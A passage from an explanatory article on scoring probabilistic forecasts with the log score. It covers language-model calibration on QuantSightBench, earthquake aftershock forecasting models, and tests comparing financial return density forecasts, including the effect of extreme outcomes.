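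Their main objection doesn't apply to the Covid-19 hub or to FluSight's quantile forecasts, since the organisers specify each quantile. Their other argument, that a density contains more information, still applies, though with 23 quantiles most of the missing information is in the tails.

### Intervals from language models

The objection applies more strongly to *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a recent test that asked eleven language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. In the main version, the models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 older articles before answering.

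None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% of the outcomes inside its intervals, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those over 100,000.

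Coverage alone gives a minimum for what overconfidence would cost in nats. A model that states 90% for something that happens 79.1% of the time loses

0.791 × ln(0.791/0.9) + 0.209 × ln(0.209/0.1) = 0.05

on the question of hit or miss. For DeepSeek v3.2, the figure is 0.28. If the models had stated full densities that agreed with their intervals, their expected log scores would have fallen short of the ceiling by at least this much. The actual shortfall could be far larger, because the calculation ignores how far outside the interval the outcomes fell.

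To take account of distance, Qin and Andriushchenko apply the interval score to the logarithms of the numbers, so that a question about millions counts no more than a question about tens. An interval from 50 to 200 then has a width of ln 4, or 1.39. If the answer is 400, the penalty for the miss is 20 × ln 2, and the score is 15.25. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. An interval that contained the answer would score that badly only if its upper end were about 1,500 times its lower end, so misses presumably account for most of the average. When the prompt didn't mention 90%, the average worsened to 11.44 and coverage fell to 68%.

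The log transformation keeps the score proper, but only for forecasters who report the 5% and 95% quantiles. The printed prompt specifies a lower number, a median and an upper number at a given probability level, but not how to divide the remaining 10% between the two tails. A model that gave the shortest 90% interval for a skewed quantity would lose points because its endpoints wouldn't be those quantiles. That couldn't explain the low coverage, though, since the shortest 90% interval should also contain the answer 90% of the time.

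Some of the questions may also be too easy to count as forecasts. Of the paper's three example questions, one asks for the annual climate finance that rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, and another asks for the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash. News reports had given both answers, $300 billion and 260, before the forecasting period began in September 2025. Such questions would tend to make the models look better calibrated about the future than they are.

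## Earthquake forecasts: nats per earthquake over a spatially uniform map

Influenza forecasters moved to quantiles, but seismologists kept the log score. Quantiles would be awkward for them because places on a map have no natural order. Seismologists forecast where earthquakes will occur, how many there will be and sometimes how large they will be, and the log score works slightly differently for each.

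### From a range to a map

Divide a map into n cells of equal area. A forecaster divides the probability among the cells, and an earthquake then occurs in a cell with probability p. A uniform map gives every cell 1/n, so the gain for that earthquake is

ln p − ln (1/n) = ln (n × p)

This is the formula for Metaculus' discrete questions, with cells in place of possible answers. Seismologists call its average over many earthquakes the spatial information gain, in nats per earthquake. The effective width becomes an effective area:

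effective area = area of the map × e^(−gain)

The concentration factor, e^gain, is the inverse of this area's share of the map. It is how many times more probability the forecast put where earthquakes occurred than the uniform map did, averaged geometrically over the earthquakes.

Kagan (2008), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, gives an example with three zones:

| Share of the map | Share of earthquakes | Density relative to uniform | Gain per earthquake (nats) |
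|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

A forecaster who states these shares correctly has an average gain of 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.42 nats, which Kagan gives as 0.6 bits. The effective area is 66% of the map.

Kagan's real forecasts covered two regions of the western Pacific. They were smoothed maps of past earthquakes, with 1% of the total spread evenly over each region in case an earthquake struck where none had been recorded recently. This guards against very low scores, as the floor on Metaculus does. The expected gains were 1.64 and 2.34 nats, and the earthquakes of 2004–2006 gave similar results.

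### QuakeGen and the US Geological Survey's model

A large earthquake, or mainshock, sets off aftershocks that can continue for years. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) introduces QuakeGen, which forecasts aftershocks with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It takes maps of the earthquakes in the 32 days before the mainshock and the first 1.6 hours after it, and generates possible maps of aftershock counts on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The forecast is the average of 100 generated maps.

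Zhu trained QuakeGen on 2,046 sequences from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on the aftershocks of 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025. He compared it with the Reasenberg–Jones model, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) uses for its public aftershock forecasts. The USGS model spreads probability equally in all directions around the mainshock and each early aftershock, but aftershocks tend to follow the fault. After the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, the aftershocks extended about 150 km along a narrow line. QuakeGen reproduced that line, while the USGS model produced a broad circle.

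| Hours after the mainshock | Gain, QuakeGen | Gain, USGS | Concentration, QuakeGen | Concentration, USGS | Effective area, QuakeGen | Effective area, USGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.65 | 2.23 | 38 | 9.3 | 2.6% of the map | 11% |
| 48 | 2.28 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 10% | 21% |
| 720 | 1.64 | 0.99 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 19% | 37% |

The gains are medians across the 80 sequences, so a sequence with a hundred aftershocks counts as much as one with thousands. The two medians in the same row may come from different sequences, so the 1.42-nat difference at 3 hours isn't necessarily QuakeGen's typical lead.

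The 3-hour result has a bigger problem, because Zhu starts every window at the mainshock and scores all the aftershocks in it, including those from the first 1.6 hours, which both models had already received as input. In many regions, the USGS model assumes that the aftershock rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the mainshock plus 26 minutes. At that rate, about three-quarters of the aftershocks in the first three hours would occur in the first 1.6. A neural network can score high by copying these onto its map, which a model made of smooth halos can't do as precisely. Only about a fifth of the first month's aftershocks would occur that early, so the 720-hour result is a much better test of forecasting. QuakeGen still leads there by 0.65 nats, or almost twice the concentration.

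Zhu's second comparison avoids the problem, because the forecasts use only earthquakes from before the window. It compares QuakeGen with the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model (ETAS), in which every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of further earthquakes nearby, in two regions of southern California in 2016 and 2017. At 24 hours, the median gain was 1.66 nats for QuakeGen and 1.49 for ETAS. The difference of 0.17 nats means QuakeGen put 19% more probability where earthquakes occurred. At 168 hours, the gains were 1.64 for QuakeGen and 1.33 for ETAS.

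Even this smaller lead may overstate what the neural network adds. QuakeGen received a map of long-term earthquake rates, while this version of ETAS assumed the same background rate everywhere in a region. The ETAS calculation also left out aftershocks of earthquakes that occurred during the window. That omission matters more over longer windows and may partly explain why the median ratio of predicted to observed earthquakes fell from 0.80 at one day to 0.63 at seven days.

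### Adding empty land

Zhu argues that the gains are comparable across maps of very different size because no dimension of the map enters the formula. This is true if the pattern of earthquakes is enlarged in proportion to the map, but not if we only add quiet land. Suppose we add land around the map until it has four times the area and four times as many cells, and that the new cells have no earthquakes and no forecast probability. Then p stays the same, n quadruples, and every gain rises by ln 4 = 1.39 nats, just as gains rise on Metaculus when a question's range is widened. QuakeGen's gain at 720 hours would rise from 1.64 to 3.03 nats, and its effective area would fall from 19% of the map to 5%, though it would stay the same in square kilometres.

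Zhu partly prevents this by scaling each map to the estimated rupture length. The map extends two rupture lengths from the centre in each direction, but never less than 16 km or more than 400 km. By Zhu's formula, a magnitude 5 earthquake has a rupture of 1.7 km, so without the minimum its map would extend only 3.4 km. The minimum makes the map's area 22 times as large, which could add up to 3.1 nats to the gain if the aftershocks stay close to the rupture. Above magnitude 8, the maximum shrinks the map, which can reduce the gain. A gain for a small mainshock is therefore not comparable with a gain for a very large one.

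Comparing the two models with each other is safer because both are scored on the same map. Adding empty land to the map raises both gains by the same amount, less a loss for any probability a model places there. A model that put 10% of its probability in the added land would gain 0.11 nats less from the change than a model that put none there.

Kagan had already warned that extending a region into quiet areas would raise the score significantly. One of his Pacific forecasts had the same gain as QuakeGen's at 720 hours, 1.64 nats, but that doesn't mean the two were equally skilful. He cited models similar to his own with concentration factors of only 1.6 in Japan and Greece, 3.4 in California and 4.5 in New Zealand, and thought these were low because the regions covered only seismically active areas. For the whole Earth, he estimated a factor of 10 to 25.

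A baseline built from past seismicity, the equivalent of climatology, would remove most of this effect. It would give the empty land almost no probability, so adding the land would hardly change the gain. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) discusses a similar correction for earthquake alarms, which weights the area under alarm by its usual seismicity. The objection to this weighting is that an alarm in a quiet district would count for little, although an earthquake there could do more harm because nobody had prepared for it.

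*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) recommends comparing forecasts with complete randomness to measure how predictable earthquakes are in total, and with ETAS to measure the progress of new models. On a map, the comparison with randomness also depends on the choice of boundary.

The gain also depends on the size of the cells. *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (2019) reports that one model's gain over another increased steadily as the cells became smaller. Large cells hide differences in where the models place probability within them.

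### Timing and the expected count

The spatial gain takes the number of earthquakes as given. To score their timing, a forecaster states a rate λ(t), in earthquakes per day, which can change from moment to moment. The score for the whole period is the point-process log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = sum of ln λ(tᵢ) over the earthquakes − ∫ λ(t) dt

The integral is the number of earthquakes the forecaster expected. We can see why we subtract it by dividing the period into intervals of length δ, so short that none contains more than one earthquake. The forecast gives a probability of λδ to an earthquake in an interval and 1 − λδ to none. An interval with an earthquake scores ln λ + ln δ, and the ln δ term is the same for every forecaster. An interval without one scores ln (1 − λδ), which is almost exactly −λδ. Over the whole period, these small losses add up to the expected count.

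Without the subtraction, a forecaster could raise the score indefinitely by predicting more earthquakes. Suppose 14 occur in a week:

| Forecast rate per day | Sum of ln λ | Expected count | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 14 | −4.3 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 28 | −8.6 |

If a forecaster states a constant rate and expects r times as many earthquakes as occur, the loss per earthquake is r − 1 − ln r nats, the same gap that made the log score proper. Forecasting twice as many earthquakes as occur loses 0.31 nats per earthquake and forecasting half as many loses 0.19, so overpredicting is worse here than underpredicting by the same factor.

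Seismologists often add up expected counts over cells instead of continuous time. A cell with an expected count of x and an observed count of y scores y ln x − x. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is the log score of a Poisson distribution, apart from a term that depends only on y. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events occurring at a given rate, and aftershocks are not independent. But if the true mean count is μ, the expected score is μ ln x − x, which is highest at x = μ whatever the distribution. A forecaster who states only a mean can therefore use the score without assuming a Poisson distribution.

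The baseline for timing is a constant rate. A flat density over a week makes all times equally likely for an earthquake that is assumed to happen, whereas a constant rate also gives the expected number of earthquakes. Someone has to estimate that rate, usually from past earthquakes. If the baseline rate is one earthquake a day and the new period averages two a day, a forecaster who states a constant rate of two a day gains 0.19 nats per earthquake without knowing anything about when they will occur.

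A timing score of zero has no special meaning until we subtract the baseline's score. Zhu reports median timing scores for QuakeGen of 4.48 at 3 hours and 0.99 at 720 hours, without subtracting a baseline. A forecast of the correct total would get these scores for sequences averaging 240 and 7.3 aftershocks a day, so the decline could simply reflect fewer aftershocks per day. The USGS model scored 4.47 and 0.53, so QuakeGen was barely ahead at 3 hours but well ahead at 720 hours. Zhu's score uses only the average rate in each window, so it measures how well a model predicts the number of aftershocks, but not when they occur within the window.

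Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, compare models by subtracting one average log-likelihood from another. They tested five neural networks on earthquake catalogues from California, and none outperformed ETAS. The networks were weakest during large sequences, probably because they ignored the magnitudes of earlier earthquakes. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, later gave a network ETAS's timing estimates as an input. That network had a higher timing score than ETAS on all five EarthquakeNPP catalogues when it could use the smallest earthquakes in each.

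### More earthquakes than in any simulation

ETAS forecasters often simulate the coming month many times and use the share of simulations with n earthquakes as the probability of n. If more earthquakes occur than in any simulation, that share is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so someone has to decide what score to give the forecast.

Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, studied how much this decision matters. They compared two versions of ETAS in the Sichuan–Yunnan region for each of the 288 months from 2000 to 2023. One assumed a uniform background rate, and the other let it vary across the map. Each month they fitted both versions to earlier earthquakes only and ran 100,000 simulations of each. They smoothed the simulated counts into a probability distribution and tried three treatments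 for counts beyond the simulated range:

- extend the distribution with a power law, a slowly falling curve, fitted to the upper 30% of the simulated counts
- assign a fixed probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which scores −23.0 nats
- leave the outcome out

The fixed probability favors neither model when the observed count is outside both models' simulated ranges, because their scores are then equal. But it can exaggerate a small difference between the models when the count is outside only one range. Suppose the highest simulated count is 390 for one model and 400 for the other, and 395 earthquakes occur. If the second model gives that count a probability of one in a million, it scores −13.8 and gains 9.2 nats over the first, even though their forecasts may be almost the same.

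Cases like this occurred in the months after large earthquakes, when the version with a variable background produced more extreme counts. For earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above, the fixed probability gave that version a larger cumulative gain than the power law did at four of the six cell sizes. Li and colleagues call this advantage illusory. Omitting the outcome causes a smaller bias, but if only one model is out of range, this removes the month from the comparison, including that model's failure.

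They recommend the power law, which has support from the theory of aftershocks. It makes the score depend on how one fits the curve, though. In May 2008, the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake and its aftershocks exceeded every simulation of both models. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with different shares of the simulated counts. These are the results for magnitude 3 and above in the whole region, converted from base-10 logarithms:

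| Share of counts used to fit the power law | Score, uniform background | Score, variable background | Gain of variable over uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35.7 | −53.9 | −18.3 |
| 20% | −41.5 | −42.4 | −0.9 |
| 30% | −44.6 | −39.8 | 4.8 |
| 40% | −37.0 | −35.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | −28.3 | −27.9 | 0.5 |

The gain for this month varies by 23 nats across the rows, even though every row uses the same simulations and outcome. Li and colleagues chose 30% because it was the smallest share that gave a result for both models at every magnitude threshold. The rule is reasonable, but it also happens to give the variable version its largest gain in the table. The fixed probability would have given a gain of zero and much higher scores for both models.

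The evidence for the variable background extends beyond that month. With the power law, its cumulative gain for the whole region kept rising in the months after the earthquake. The gain was also consistently positive for magnitudes from 3 or 3.5 upwards at all cell sizes. For larger earthquakes in small cells, chance dominated the results.

All the scores in the table mean that the models gave almost no probability to what happened. Li and colleagues point out that more simulations might not solve this, because ETAS doesn't represent the slow build-up of stress on particular faults. Forecasters could at least state the tail of the distribution before the month begins, as Kagan did with the 1% spread over the map, so that the organisers don't have to fill in any probability afterwards.

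### Do earlier earthquakes help to predict magnitude?

Most forecasting models assume that an earthquake's size doesn't depend on the sizes of earlier ones. They draw every magnitude from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Sornette and Petrillo (2026), in *Earthquake magnitude dependence*, tested an alternative in which the number of aftershocks falls less steeply with magnitude up to the size of the earthquake that triggered them, and more steeply above it.

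To isolate magnitude, they took the time and place of each earthquake as given. All the competing models used the same probabilities that each earlier earthquake had triggered it. The catalogue reports magnitudes to 0.01, so each forecast assigned a probability to each reported value. For each earthquake, they subtracted a competitor's log probability of the reported magnitude from the new law's, then added up the differences.

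The models were fitted to southern Californian earthquakes from before 2019. Over the 9,568 earthquakes of 2019–2022, the new law gained 94.5 nats over a local Gutenberg–Richter law and 24.8 nats over a stronger competitor, in which the steepness could vary smoothly with the size of the triggering earthquake. The gain of 24.8 nats is only 0.0026 nats per earthquake, but it means that the new law gave the whole set of magnitudes a probability 60 billion times as high as the competitor did.

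This ratio overstates the evidence because earthquakes in the same sequence tend to favour the same model. If 25 earthquakes in a swarm all give the same gain for the same reason, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. Sornette and Petrillo therefore linked any two earthquakes within 1 km and one day of each other and treated each connected chain as a group, which gave 5,309 groups. They subtracted the average gain from each earthquake's gain, summed the results within each group, and squared the group totals. The sum of these squares, with a tiny correction for the number of groups, is the estimated variance of the total gain.

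The resulting standard error is 10.5 nats, so the gain of 24.8 is about 2.4 standard errors above zero. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the calculation treats the groups as independent and ignores errors in the fitted parameters. Two swarms near Brawley accounted for 17% of the earthquakes but 60% of the gain. When Sornette and Petrillo removed the area around the swarms and refitted the models, the gain was 8.7 nats, with a standard error of 2.9.

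They then applied the models, without refitting, to 5,986 earthquakes from 2023–2025. The new law gained another 8.8 nats, with a standard error of 4.6, almost all from outside the Brawley area. The evidence for some dependence on earlier magnitudes is therefore fairly good, though the effect is small. Stricter rules for excluding periods when the network probably missed small earthquakes reduced the 2019–2022 gain to about 8 nats.

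Xiong and colleagues found that their network had no consistent gain over Gutenberg–Richter in forecasting magnitudes. This is only weak evidence against the new law, because the part of the network that forecasts magnitudes doesn't receive the network's summary of earlier earthquakes.

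## Financial returns: small gains, sampling error and extreme outcomes

Seismologists can draw a border around their map, but the log return on a share has no natural limits. It is the logarithm of the ratio of today's price to yesterday's, and a price can fall almost to zero or rise indefinitely. A uniform density over an infinite range would have a height of zero, so every outcome would score minus infinity.

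Choosing a finite range for the uniform baseline still causes problems. Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, and the forecaster knows this. The average gain is 1.58 nats over a uniform density from −10% to 10%, and 3.19 nats over one from −50% to 50%. The wider range inflates the gain, as it does on Metaculus, but with the narrower range the baseline scores minus infinity if the share ever falls 12% in a day.

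### A standard model as the baseline

Economists therefore measure gains over a standard model. A common choice is GARCH, a model from 1986 in which the variance of today's return depends on recent squared returns and recent variances. Wang and Rachev (2025) used it as one of the baselines for testing a neural network in *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting*.

Models like GARCH are useful because markets have quiet and turbulent periods. Suppose the standard deviation of returns is 1% on half of all days and 2% on the rest, and a forecaster always knows which kind of day is coming. The forecaster would gain an average of 0.11 nats a day over a single bell curve with the same overall variance, but much less over a GARCH model that already predicted most of these changes from recent returns. Gains over good financial models therefore tend to be small.

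A baseline model can also convert an unbounded outcome, such as a return, into a number between 0 and 1: the probability that the baseline gave to a lower value. A return at the baseline's 5th percentile becomes 0.05. The baseline's density is uniform on this scale. Another model's density becomes the ratio of its original density to the baseline's, so its log score on the new scale equals its gain over the baseline.

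If the baseline is well calibrated, the converted outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that recalibrating a forecast can't gain more, on average, than the divergence of these values from a uniform distribution. A small gain may therefore mean only that the baseline had little miscalibration to remove.

### Five models of share returns

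In *Fitting Dynamic Conditional Densities to Cross-Sectional Returns with Persistent Tail Intensities*, Matsuda and Sato (2026) used this conversion to study whether the amount of probability in the tails of return distributions changes predictably over time, beyond what changes in the overall spread explain.

The 19 groups of shares in the study were the members of the S&P 500, the members of the Nikkei 225, 11 US sectors and six Japanese sectors. Each day, a model produces one density for the return on a share picked at random from the group. Its score for the day is the average log score over all the group's shares.

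All five models start from the Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

- M1 keeps the centre, spread and degrees of freedom fixed.
- M2 updates the centre and spread from returns over the past day, week and month.
- M3 also updates the degrees of freedom.
- M4 adds a correction to M2 that raises or lowers the density in the tails.
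- M5 adds the same correction to M3.

Matsuda and Sato fitted the models to returns from mid-2016 to the end of 2023. They then kept the coefficients fixed and tested one-day-ahead forecasts until 24 July 2026, on 642 US and 624 Japanese trading days. They converted the average difference in log score between two models into a percentage:

improvement = 100 × (e^(average difference) − 1)

They did this for the returns themselves and again after removing the main movement that the shares in each group had in common.

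| Returns | Shares | M4 over M2 | M5 over M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | S&P 500 | +0.292% | +0.220% |
| As observed | Nikkei 225 | +0.263% | +0.300% |
| Common movement removed | S&P 500 | −0.005% | −0.018% |
| Common movement removed | Nikkei 225 | +0.047% | +0.101% |

For the returns as observed, M4 scored higher than M2 in 11 of the 19 groups, and M5 scored higher than M3 in 14.

### What a gain of 0.3% measures

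The 0.300% for the Nikkei means that M5 assigned, on average, 0.3% more density than M3 to the returns that occurred. The average is a geometric mean that weights all days equally, and all shares equally within each day. The difference is 0.0030 nats. For differences this small, the percentage is almost exactly 100 times the number of nats.

The 0.3% figure would be the growth per bet of a gambler who used M5's probabilities against odds set from M3's. No stock exchange offers that bet, and the figure is not an investment return. It also doesn't mean that M5's errors were 0.3% smaller or that its log score was 0.3% higher. A percentage of the score itself would depend on whether returns were in decimals or per cent.

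Averaging percentage improvements directly is also misleading. If a model places twice its rival's density on one outcome and half on the next, the improvements are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. The log differences are +0.69 and −0.69 nats, which average zero, so the two models score equally. It is safer to average the log differences and then convert the result to a percentage, as Matsuda and Sato did.

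A gain of 0.3% may still reflect a real improvement. Matsuda and Sato also simulated returns whose tails varied in the way M4 and M5 assume, and the median gain over M2 was still only 0.025% to 0.055%. The log score averages over all returns, most of which fall in the middle of the distribution, where the correction changes little.

The correction matters more for forecasts of the 1% quantile, the level that returns should fall below only 1% of the time. On a loss that scores only this quantile, M5's average was 7.0% lower than M3's for the Nikkei and 0.8% lower for the S&P.

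### Telling a gain from luck

A small average gain could be luck, so we need its standard error. For each outcome, we subtract one forecast's log score from the other's to get a difference d. If the n outcomes are independent, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of d divided by √n.

Suppose that returns follow a bell curve. One forecaster states it correctly, and a rival overstates the standard deviation by 20%. For a return z standard deviations from the centre, the correct forecast's lead is

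d = ln 1.2 − (z²/2) × (1 − 1/1.44) = 0.182 − 0.153z²

Since z² averages 1, the average lead is 0.030 nats. The standard deviation of z² is √2, so the standard deviation of d is 0.153 × 1.414 = 0.216 nats, about seven times the average lead. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, we need

n = (2 × 0.216 / 0.0295)² ≈ 215

Detecting a 20% error in the spread would take about ten months of daily returns. Even that may not be enough, because the observed average will fall below its expected value about half the time. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, we would need about 420 outcomes.

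The forecasts need to be compared on the same outcomes. If each forecaster were scored on a different set of days, the effect of calm or volatile days would not cancel. The standard deviation of the difference would be 0.86 nats instead of 0.216, and each forecaster would need about 3,400 outcomes.

The share of days won is a poor substitute for the average score. The correct forecast wins whenever the return is within 1.09 standard deviations of the centre, which happens on 73% of days. But a forecast can win most of the time and still have the lower average score, as the bell curve did on the three train journeys.

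### Correcting for serial dependence

The calculation assumes that the differences are independent, but financial differences often come in runs. A forecaster who states too wide a spread will lose a little on nearly every day of a quiet month. Let γ₀ be the variance of the differences and γⱼ the covariance between differences j days apart. The variance of the average is then approximately

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / n

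If each difference has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before, 0.04 with the one before that, and so on, the variance is 1.5 times as large. The example then needs about 320 outcomes instead of 215.

The sum has to stop at some lag. Forecasts made k days ahead overlap, so even a perfect forecaster can have dependent errors up to k − 1 days apart. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, one option is to stop at lag k − 1. Another is to use about n^(1/4) lags, or five for 642 days, and give the longer lags less weight. Matsuda and Sato used 22 lags, about a month of trading.

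The test statistic that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995 is the average difference divided by its corrected standard error. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. If two forecasts have the same expected score, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The Diebold–Mariano test works with many measures of forecast error. In *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, Amisano and Giacomini adapted it to the log scores of density forecasts and let the user give some outcomes more weight than others. With equal weights, their version tests the average difference in log score. The forecasts can come from almost any kind of model. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) note in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density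 Forecasts in Tails* that the test remains valid with fitted models if each forecast uses only a fixed number of recent observations.

M5 beat M3 on the returns as observed in 14 groups, and its lead was significant in four of them. If the models were equally good, we would expect M5 to have a significant lead in about 0.5 of the 19 groups on average, so four is encouraging. The groups overlap, though, so if M5 beat M3 on the S&P 500 by luck, the same luck would also help it on several US sectors.

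Testing a model's forecasts is different from testing its parameters, because a pattern can be real and still be too weak, or too hard to estimate, to improve forecasts. For the S&P 500 returns with the common movement removed, Matsuda and Sato found very strong evidence in the fitting data that the two tails vary together (p < 0.00001), yet M5's forecasts scored slightly worse than M3's. Diebold's retrospective, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, criticizes researchers for often using the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares forecasts, to compare models, when simpler and more convincing tests on the full sample exist.

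### One very bad day

A single extreme return can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones in a forecast's total log score. The table gives the log scores of four forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 1, for returns at the centre and at two and six standard deviations from it.

| Forecast | Centre | Two standard deviations | Six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | −0.92 | −2.92 | −18.92 |
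| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | −0.83 | −3.06 | −10.21 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | −0.71 | −3.26 | −8.41 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | −0.45 | −3.67 | −7.67 |

For the six-standard-deviation return, the bell curve scores −½ ln(2π) − 6²/2 = −18.92. The Student-t with five degrees of freedom has a density of 0.490 × (1 + z²/3)⁻³, so it scores ln 0.490 − 3 ln 13 = −8.41. The difference is 10.5 nats, so the Student-t density at that return is about 37,000 times the bell curve's.

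When returns follow the bell curve, the bell curve forecast scores an average of only 0.025 nats a day more than this Student-t. One return of six standard deviations would cancel about 420 days of that lead. In a one-year test, the ranking of the two forecasts could therefore depend entirely on whether such a return occurred.

### March 2020

Ataei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Financial Chaos*, report a case in which most of a gain came from one month. They forecast the logarithm of a monthly index of how much returns differ among the 1,000 largest US shares. They tested one-month-ahead forecasts for the 252 months from 2005 to 2025, refitting the models each January.

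Three of their models use the same information but assume different distributions for the part they can't predict. One uses a normal distribution, another uses a Student-t, and the third adds random upward bursts to a normal distribution, which gives it a heavy upper tail.

| Distribution | Average, all months | March 2020 alone | Average without March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | −0.320 | −26.6 | −0.215 |
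| Student-t | −0.253 | −10.0 | −0.214 |
| Bell curve with bursts | −0.231 | −8.7 | −0.197 |

Over the whole period, the burst model scored 22.4 nats more than the bell curve, and 17.8 of those came from March 2020. Its improvement was 9.3% a month with March 2020 included and 1.8% without it. The Student-t scored 16.7 nats more than the bell curve, and all but 0.1 came from that month.

Leaving out March 2020 even reverses some rankings. Ataei and colleagues also tested a model that switches between three market regimes and includes bursts. It beat a simple bell-curve model by 0.040 nats a month over the whole period, but trailed it by 0.045 without that month.

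None of the 17 other models had a statistically significant lead over that simple model. The Diebold–Mariano statistic was 0.98 for the Student-t and 1.08 for the burst model, and the highest for any model was 1.31. (Ataei and colleagues treat these values as descriptive, because most of their models contain the simple one as a special case.)

These statistics are close to 1 for an arithmetic reason. Suppose that one outcome out of n gives a lead of M nats and the others give no lead. The average lead is M/n. The standard deviation is about M/√n, so the standard error is also about M/n, and the statistic is about 1 however large M is. With four equally large leads, it would be about 2. A lead that comes from a single event therefore can't be significant under this test.

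Inflation forecasts show a similar pattern. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) compares ways of combining density forecasts from surveys, using an equally weighted average as the baseline. The preferred method fell behind for part of the middle of the sample, then made its largest gains during the Covid-19 pandemic and the inflation surge that followed.

### Is this sensitivity a fault?

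There is a good case that the log score's sensitivity to extreme outcomes is a weakness. A reader who sees an average gain of 0.067 nats a month for the Student-t will probably expect something similar next year, even though the gain in an ordinary month was almost zero. The score of an extreme outcome also depends on a part of the curve that the forecaster had hardly any data to fit. In the table of six-standard-deviation returns, the three Student-t forecasts differ by up to 2.5 nats, and years of ordinary returns may do little to show which tail is right. An evaluator who wants a more robust comparison can use the CRPS, on which the bell curve, Student-t and burst models scored almost the same, at 0.172, 0.171 and 0.169 (lower is better).

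The opposite argument is that the user most needs to know about the extreme outcome. A bell curve implies a return beyond six standard deviations about once in 500 million days. The Student-t with five degrees of freedom implies one about every 1,750 days, or seven years of trading. Such a return would be very strong evidence against the bell curve, and it could ruin a bank that had used the bell curve to set its reserves.

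Lerch and colleagues connect this argument to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two fully specified densities is true, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign to all the data. The logarithm of that ratio is the total difference in log score, so reducing the influence of extreme outcomes would discard some of the evidence.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. If the bell curve and the burst model were the only two possibilities, the 17.8 nats from March 2020 would favour the burst model by more than 50 million to one. That settles which of the two better described the risk of such a month. We can infer very little from it about the average gain over the next 252 months, which depends on how many similar months occur. A report should therefore give the average both with and without the most influential outcome, as Ataei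 and colleagues do, or show it beside a chart of the cumulative gain.

The average without the extreme month shouldn't replace the full average, though, because leaving out extreme outcomes after the fact rewards forecasters who said they couldn't happen. Cleaning the data can have a similar effect. Wang and Rachev, for example, winsorised their returns at the 1% level, replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones, so a model of those returns doesn't have to describe the largest losses.

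### Why scoring only the crashes fails

A risk manager may care only about large losses, but comparing forecasters only on the days when large losses occurred makes the log score improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks a crash has a 5% chance. If only crash days count, she can report a 100% chance instead and keep the relative probabilities of different crashes the same. Her density at every crash is then 20 times higher, so she gains 3.0 nats on every day that is scored, and the ordinary days on which the exaggeration would lower her score are left out.

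Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, outcomes follow a standard bell curve, and a third of the variance comes from a signal that some forecasters can see. The perfect forecaster uses the signal correctly. The extremist sees the same signal but adds 2.5 to the centre of every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average log score, all outcomes | Average log score, top 5% of outcomes |
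|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| No signal | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues see the same mistake in the public attention given to economists who predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08. Someone who predicts a crisis every year will always look good if people check forecasts only after a crisis.

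A weighted log score has the same fault if the weight depends only on the outcome, as in Amisano and Giacomini's test. Diks and colleagues show this with a bell curve and a Student-t with five degrees of freedom. The Student-t has the higher density below about −2.5 standard deviations. If only returns below −3 standard deviations count, the Student-t gets the higher score on every day that counts, even if returns actually follow the bell curve.

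### The censored likelihood

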